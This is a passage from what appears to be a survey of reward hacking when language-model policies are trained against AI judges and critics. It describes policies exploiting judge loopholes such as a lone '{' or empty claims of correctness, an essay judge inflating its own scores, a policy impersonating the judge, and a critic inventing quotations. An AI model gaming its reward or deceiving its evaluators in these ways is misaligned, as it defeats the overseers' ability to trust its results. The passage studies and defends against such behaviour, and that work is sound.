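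The only programming benchmark was MBPP, where a 1-billion-parameter policy with a critic of the same size solved 66.7% of the tasks, compared with 61.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a 6-billion-parameter Bi-NAC system scored 49.3% and a 7-billion-parameter GRPO model scored 43.6%. Singh and colleagues didn't test agents or repository tasks. One model acting as both policy and critic did about as well as two models, so the benefit doesn't depend on having a separate critic.

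There is little direct evidence that feedback can be correct but ineffective. The generic instruction in the table was for the policy to think carefully, which barely counts as a critique. In the paper's worked example of the failure, the critic's feedback is wrong.

The evidence that a critic can become outdated is stronger. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) found that a frozen critic became less useful as the policy improved. Early in training, a policy makes coarse mistakes that general hints can fix, but later its errors are subtle and hard to locate. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) also found that critics trained to score unfinished coding attempts can be sensitive to a change of policy. Kim and colleagues therefore alternate between training the critic on the current policy's revisions and training the policy to prefer the best of the revisions that the updated critic produces.

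In ExecuCritic and Bi-NAC, tests or known answers keep both models tied to real success. The writing tasks in the Kim study have no such check, so a bias in the judge can pass to the critic and then to the policy.

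## When a model learns to satisfy the judge instead of solving the task

Even without further training, a model can start to satisfy its judge at the expense of the task. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 play both author and judge in editing 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge wrote comments and gave scores out of 10, and the author rewrote the essay. The judge's scores rose well above those of human readers using the same rubric, who thought the essays got worse in the last round. Human scores kept rising with the judge's on only one of the rubric's four items, grammar and punctuation.

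When the same model scored each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation came from the conversation that author and judge shared. A fresh session of the same model was enough to reveal it. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was smaller for GPT-4, and all of these models are now old. The effect ended with the conversation because no weights changed, but when the judge's score is a training reward, the policy keeps whatever behavior raised the score.

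### Exposure: how often a loophole pays

A policy can learn to exploit only the flaws in a judge that it happens to find. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small policy on maths problems. The only reward was the verdict of a judge asked to compare each answer with the correct one. Some judges accept strings that contain no answer, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct.

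GRPO can reinforce such a string only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues call the expected number of these rewards per training step the pattern's exposure:

exposure = attempts per step × share of attempts with the pattern × chance that the judge accepts it

Their runs used 256 attempts per step. Suppose that a policy sometimes writes one of two empty claims:

| Pattern | Share of attempts | Judge accepts | Rewarded attempts per step |
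|---|---|---|---|
| "Advanced algorithms" show that the answer is correct | 2% | 61% | 3.1 |
| Theorems prove that the answer is correct | 1% | 90% | 2.3 |

The theorem claim fools the judge more easily, but the policy should exploit the algorithm claim first because that claim earns more rewards per step. Lyu and colleagues tested this prediction in two runs, with the patterns planted in the fine-tuning data at these rates. The policy exploited the algorithm claim first both times. In one run, it wrote the theorem claim in only 0.6% of its attempts, so the measured exposures were 3.33 and 1.35.

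### The 36 main runs

Lyu and colleagues had to plant the patterns because the original policy produced them only 19 times in 174,760 attempts. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, replacing some of them with strings from 14 families. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and its share varied between starting policies. This let them change how often the policy wrote a string without changing how often a judge accepted it. They measured acceptance by submitting each string as the answer to 471 problems.

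Each run lasted 300 steps. A rule-based checker, which did not affect the reward, identified the wrong answers. A run counted as exploited if judge-accepted wrong answers from one family rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

| Judges and problems | Runs | Runs with exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Four main judges, hard problems | 12 | 7 |
| Four main judges, easy problems | 12 | 0 |
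| Three further judges, hard problems | 9 | 5 |
| No planted patterns, hard problems | 3 | 0 |

In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs, and the policy had written it most often in only two.

These 12 runs started from three fine-tuned policies, so they are not 12 independent confirmations. The six runs with only two planted patterns each are a useful further test. Lyu and colleagues chose the pairs so that exposure predicted a different winner than acceptance alone or frequency alone did, and they recorded the predictions before training. Exposure predicted the winner correctly in all six runs. It also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin, although the windows were wide (steps 44 to 153 for one run, in which exploitation began at step 60).

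### Why only on hard problems?

The original policy solved the hard problems in one or two of eight attempts and the easy problems in five to seven of eight. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of attempts at hard problems and nearly two-thirds of attempts at easy problems.

GRPO rewards an attempt for beating its group's average. On hard problems, an empty string that the judge accepted was often one of the few attempts in its group to earn any reward, so its advantage was about 1.7 to 2.0, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on easy problems. The policy also has less to gain from cheating on easy problems, because honest attempts usually succeed. A string that the judge accepts 61% of the time does much better than the average attempt at a hard problem, but no better than average at an easy one.

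The hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. But the same arithmetic applies to code, where a single false acceptance distorts the update most on problems where nearly every attempt fails.

### Accurate judges that are easy to fool

One of the judges, R1-Distill-Verifier, is a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen with extra training in checking answers. The training made it more accurate but also easier to exploit:

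| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary attempts | Accepts "{" | Hard-problem runs with exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 93.3% | 13% | 1 of 3 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier | 97.9% | 63% | 3 of 3 |
| xVerify | 98.5% | at most 0.4% | 0 of 3 |

Lyu and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy on 1,000 of the policy's attempts, which would have included hardly any empty strings. A judge can score very high on such a test and still accept "{" most of the time. Testing calibration on the same attempts would miss the problem for the same reason.

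The policy never exploited xVerify, the smallest judge, with half a billion parameters. A much larger judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted "{" on 85% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the strings on at most 1.5% of problems, so Lyu and colleagues didn't train a policy against it.

### Blocking one loophole

In four more runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject only one pattern. Two of these runs blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited before. In both, the policy switched to another pattern, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

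Even without a block, the first pattern doesn't always last. Once nearly every attempt uses it, the group's average reward approaches the rate at which the judge accepts that pattern. Only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can then have a positive average advantage. In six runs a second pattern spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Exposure at the start of training therefore predicts the first loophole but not later ones.

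### How far the loophole results generalise

The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters, the problems had whole-number answers, and the reward used the judges' verdicts but no written critiques. The three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. Even if the judge had accepted every string, exposure in those runs would have been below 0.03 rewarded attempts per step. By the study's timing formula, exploitation would then begin after roughly 10,000 steps. This extrapolates far beyond the 300-step runs, but it suggests that strings like "{" are a minor danger for a policy that hardly ever writes them.

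Code may be more vulnerable because a wrong program can look much like a correct one. Suppose 10% of a policy's attempts contain a common mistake, such as a weak path check, and the judge misses it half the time. The judge would then reward an average of 12.8 attempts with the mistake per step, without anyone having planted it. On hard problems, where the judge rejects most attempts, training could make the mistake more common without the policy having to discover an unusual trick, because it already writes the bug.

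### A judge that approved unparseable code

Some faults that code judges miss are much more basic. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, repeated an evaluation of three versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 421 short Python problems. One was the original model, one had trained on test results, and one had trained on verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B. In the first evaluation, under 1% of each model's programs had invalid syntax. In the second, the figure was still under 1% for the original model but 63% and 67% for the two trained models. Most of the invalid programs had an extra closing bracket, as in this line:

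```python
for i in range(1, len(numbers))):
```

Python can't run a program that contains this line, but the 72-billion-parameter judge approved 61% of the invalid programs from the model it had helped train. The usual summary score, the share of problems with at least one approved program in 32 attempts, fell only slightly, from 96.7% to 94.0%.

Fetanat doesn't claim that the policy learned to fool its judge, and there are good reasons to doubt that it did, although the result looks that way. The model trained on tests had the same fault, even though a program that can't run never passes a test. Both models had written valid code in the first evaluation. A damaged file or an error in loading the models could explain the change, but the surviving records aren't enough to determine the cause.

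Fetanat also added an extra bracket to the original model's programs. The judge's approval rate fell from 84% to 60%, so a policy trained against this judge would normally get more reward by leaving the bracket out. In the loophole study's terms, the judge has a serious blind spot but doesn't reward the policy for using it.

The judge would still be poor at detecting the damage, especially if developers let a model make many attempts. With one attempt per problem, the judge scored the original model 16 points higher than the damaged model, which the judge had helped train. With 128 attempts, the difference was less than one point, because the damaged model nearly always produced something the judge approved. Python's parser can detect the fault without running the code or using tests. When Fetanat counted only approved programs that also parsed, the damaged model's score with 128 attempts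 fell from 96% to 67%.

### Planted biases and incomplete rubrics

Many judges score work against a rubric, like the checklists that Claude wrote for repository issues. Nobody knows such a judge's biases in advance. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) solved this by planting a known bias. Its training environment, CHERRL, adds 0.5 to the rubric score if the answer has a particular feature. The feature is one of four: certain words, a certain format, a phrase of blessing, or praise for the answer itself.

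A 4-billion-parameter policy was trained on health questions and instruction-following tasks, with one bias per run. It exploited the bias in six of the eight task-bias combinations, starting between steps 68 and 478. It generally found a bias sooner if the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. On health questions, the policy's score started at 42.8 and rose to 47.4 after training without a bias, but fell to 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

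The team also built an agent that used the training logs to find when the hacking began. The agent had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. It came within 16 steps of the reference point in five runs and was 82 steps late in the sixth. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed three of the six cases. An answer that praises itself looks harmless alone, but comparing early answers with late ones makes the pattern plain. All six runs involved hacking, so the results don't give the agent's false-alarm rate. The study also didn't test any remedy.

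Judges also have enough flaws of their own, as Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps they looked at the rubric items for which the policy had just begun to receive credit, and asked three more capable models whether it deserved that credit. This is the share that all three rejected:

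| Questions | Weak judge, early in training | Weak judge, late in training | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

Both judges gave full credit to answers that met only part of a requirement, inferred claims that the answers didn't make, and accepted text that was merely on the right topic. In code review, the first mistake would be giving full credit for "resolves symbolic links and raises PermissionError" to a function that only raises the error.

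A better judge can't fix an incomplete rubric. On the medical questions, when the three capable models used the rubric, they preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the original for 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original for 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and very little penalised errors or padding. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

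The invented checklist for the /safedir function has a similar gap. A version that resolves links and uses commonpath, but also lets callers open files for writing, would still score 1.00 because the checklist has no item against adding write access.

### Training a policy against a critic's objections

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether written critiques make a judge harder to exploit. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train. They used correct answers only to measure the results.

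In the simplest version, the policy wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same policy also played a critic, which tried to convince the judge that the answer was wrong. The judge read both sides and voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the policy learned to insert text that impersonated the judge. About 90% of solutions contained such text by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak:

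| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge that also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The stability matters more than the two extra points because a developer without correct answers to check against can't see when accuracy peaks, and so can't choose the best version of a policy that later gets worse. Some of the stability may come from slower training, though, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the solver.

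The critic also exploited the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer critiques. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic trained in this way will exploit its judge unless something restrains it.

The critic's reward also encouraged false alarms. It was prompted to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward for objecting, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting it to under 50 words, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable and raised accuracy.

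A critic rewarded for matching human critiques can still learn to exploit the reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a critic rewarded for recall padded its critiques with extra points. When the reward also included precision, the critic eventually learned to repeat one point many times.

Debate might work for code, with hidden tests in place of the answer key. A critic could support its objection with a counterexample, as Jin and Chen suggest for judges, and the judge could then run the program instead of deciding which side argues better. But when the code's purpose is hard to specify, the two sides may disagree about the right output, which running the program won't settle.

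### Hidden tests and judge audits

Hidden tests are the most direct way to detect a policy that exploits its judge. They should include problems that the policy never trains on. Developers should avoid using the same tests to choose between many versions, because each choice favours versions that happen to suit those tests.

Tests can also limit the damage during training, as in ExecuCritic's agreement rule and COBALT's training on wrong feedback. Neither approach helps where no tests exist, but developers can still ask people to check a sample of the work the judge rates highest.

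An audit before training can catch some loopholes with less compute than a training run takes. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 attempts, about 5% of what one training run used, to measure how often a policy wrote each pattern. To audit a code judge, a developer could submit programs that don't parse, functions that return a fixed answer, and wrong programs with comments claiming that every test passes. The developer would then compare the judge's acceptance rate for each type with its rate for ordinary attempts, and check how often the policy writes each type.

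Such an audit only covers tricks that somebody has thought of, and blocking one may just move the policy to another. Mahmoud and colleagues check whatever the policy has just begun to receive credit for, which can find unexpected tricks but requires better judges or human reviewers throughout training. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair faults in the rubric before training starts.

### Refreshed critics and changing rubrics

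Updating the critic makes it harder for a policy to rely on a fixed weakness. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary experiments, using a critic that didn't train alongside the solver worked no better than using none. *Code-A1* (2026) applies a similar idea to programming by jointly training one model to write code and another to write tests for it. But as the debate results show, the updated critic may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, so it needs to be checked too.

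Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, left the judge alone and changed the rubric. At each training step, they ignored a random 30% or 50% of the requirements, so that no single one paid off every time. All the attempts at a given problem still faced the same requirements, which kept GRPO's comparisons fair. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked progress on separate questions. These are the stronger model's scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on science questions:

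| Requirements ignored at each step | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Ignoring requirements slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Training with the full rubric and stopping at its peak, near step 200, would have given a better policy than continuing to step 600 with either version of the remedy.

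### Knowing when to stop

The training judge's score usually keeps rising, so it doesn't help in deciding when to stop training. Yang and colleagues used their stronger judge every 20 steps because it cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge. This check works if the stronger judge doesn't share the weaker one's blind spots.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the policy would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, at about the time the panel's scores peaked. The two turning points were within 100 steps of each other in all four main runs.

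The signal tracks quality as the rubric defines it, so it wouldn't reveal gaps in the rubric. For code, running hidden tests at regular intervals is a better guide. A fixed limit on training length is a poor substitute, because exploitation began as early as step 40 in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs and as late as step 478 in CHERRL.
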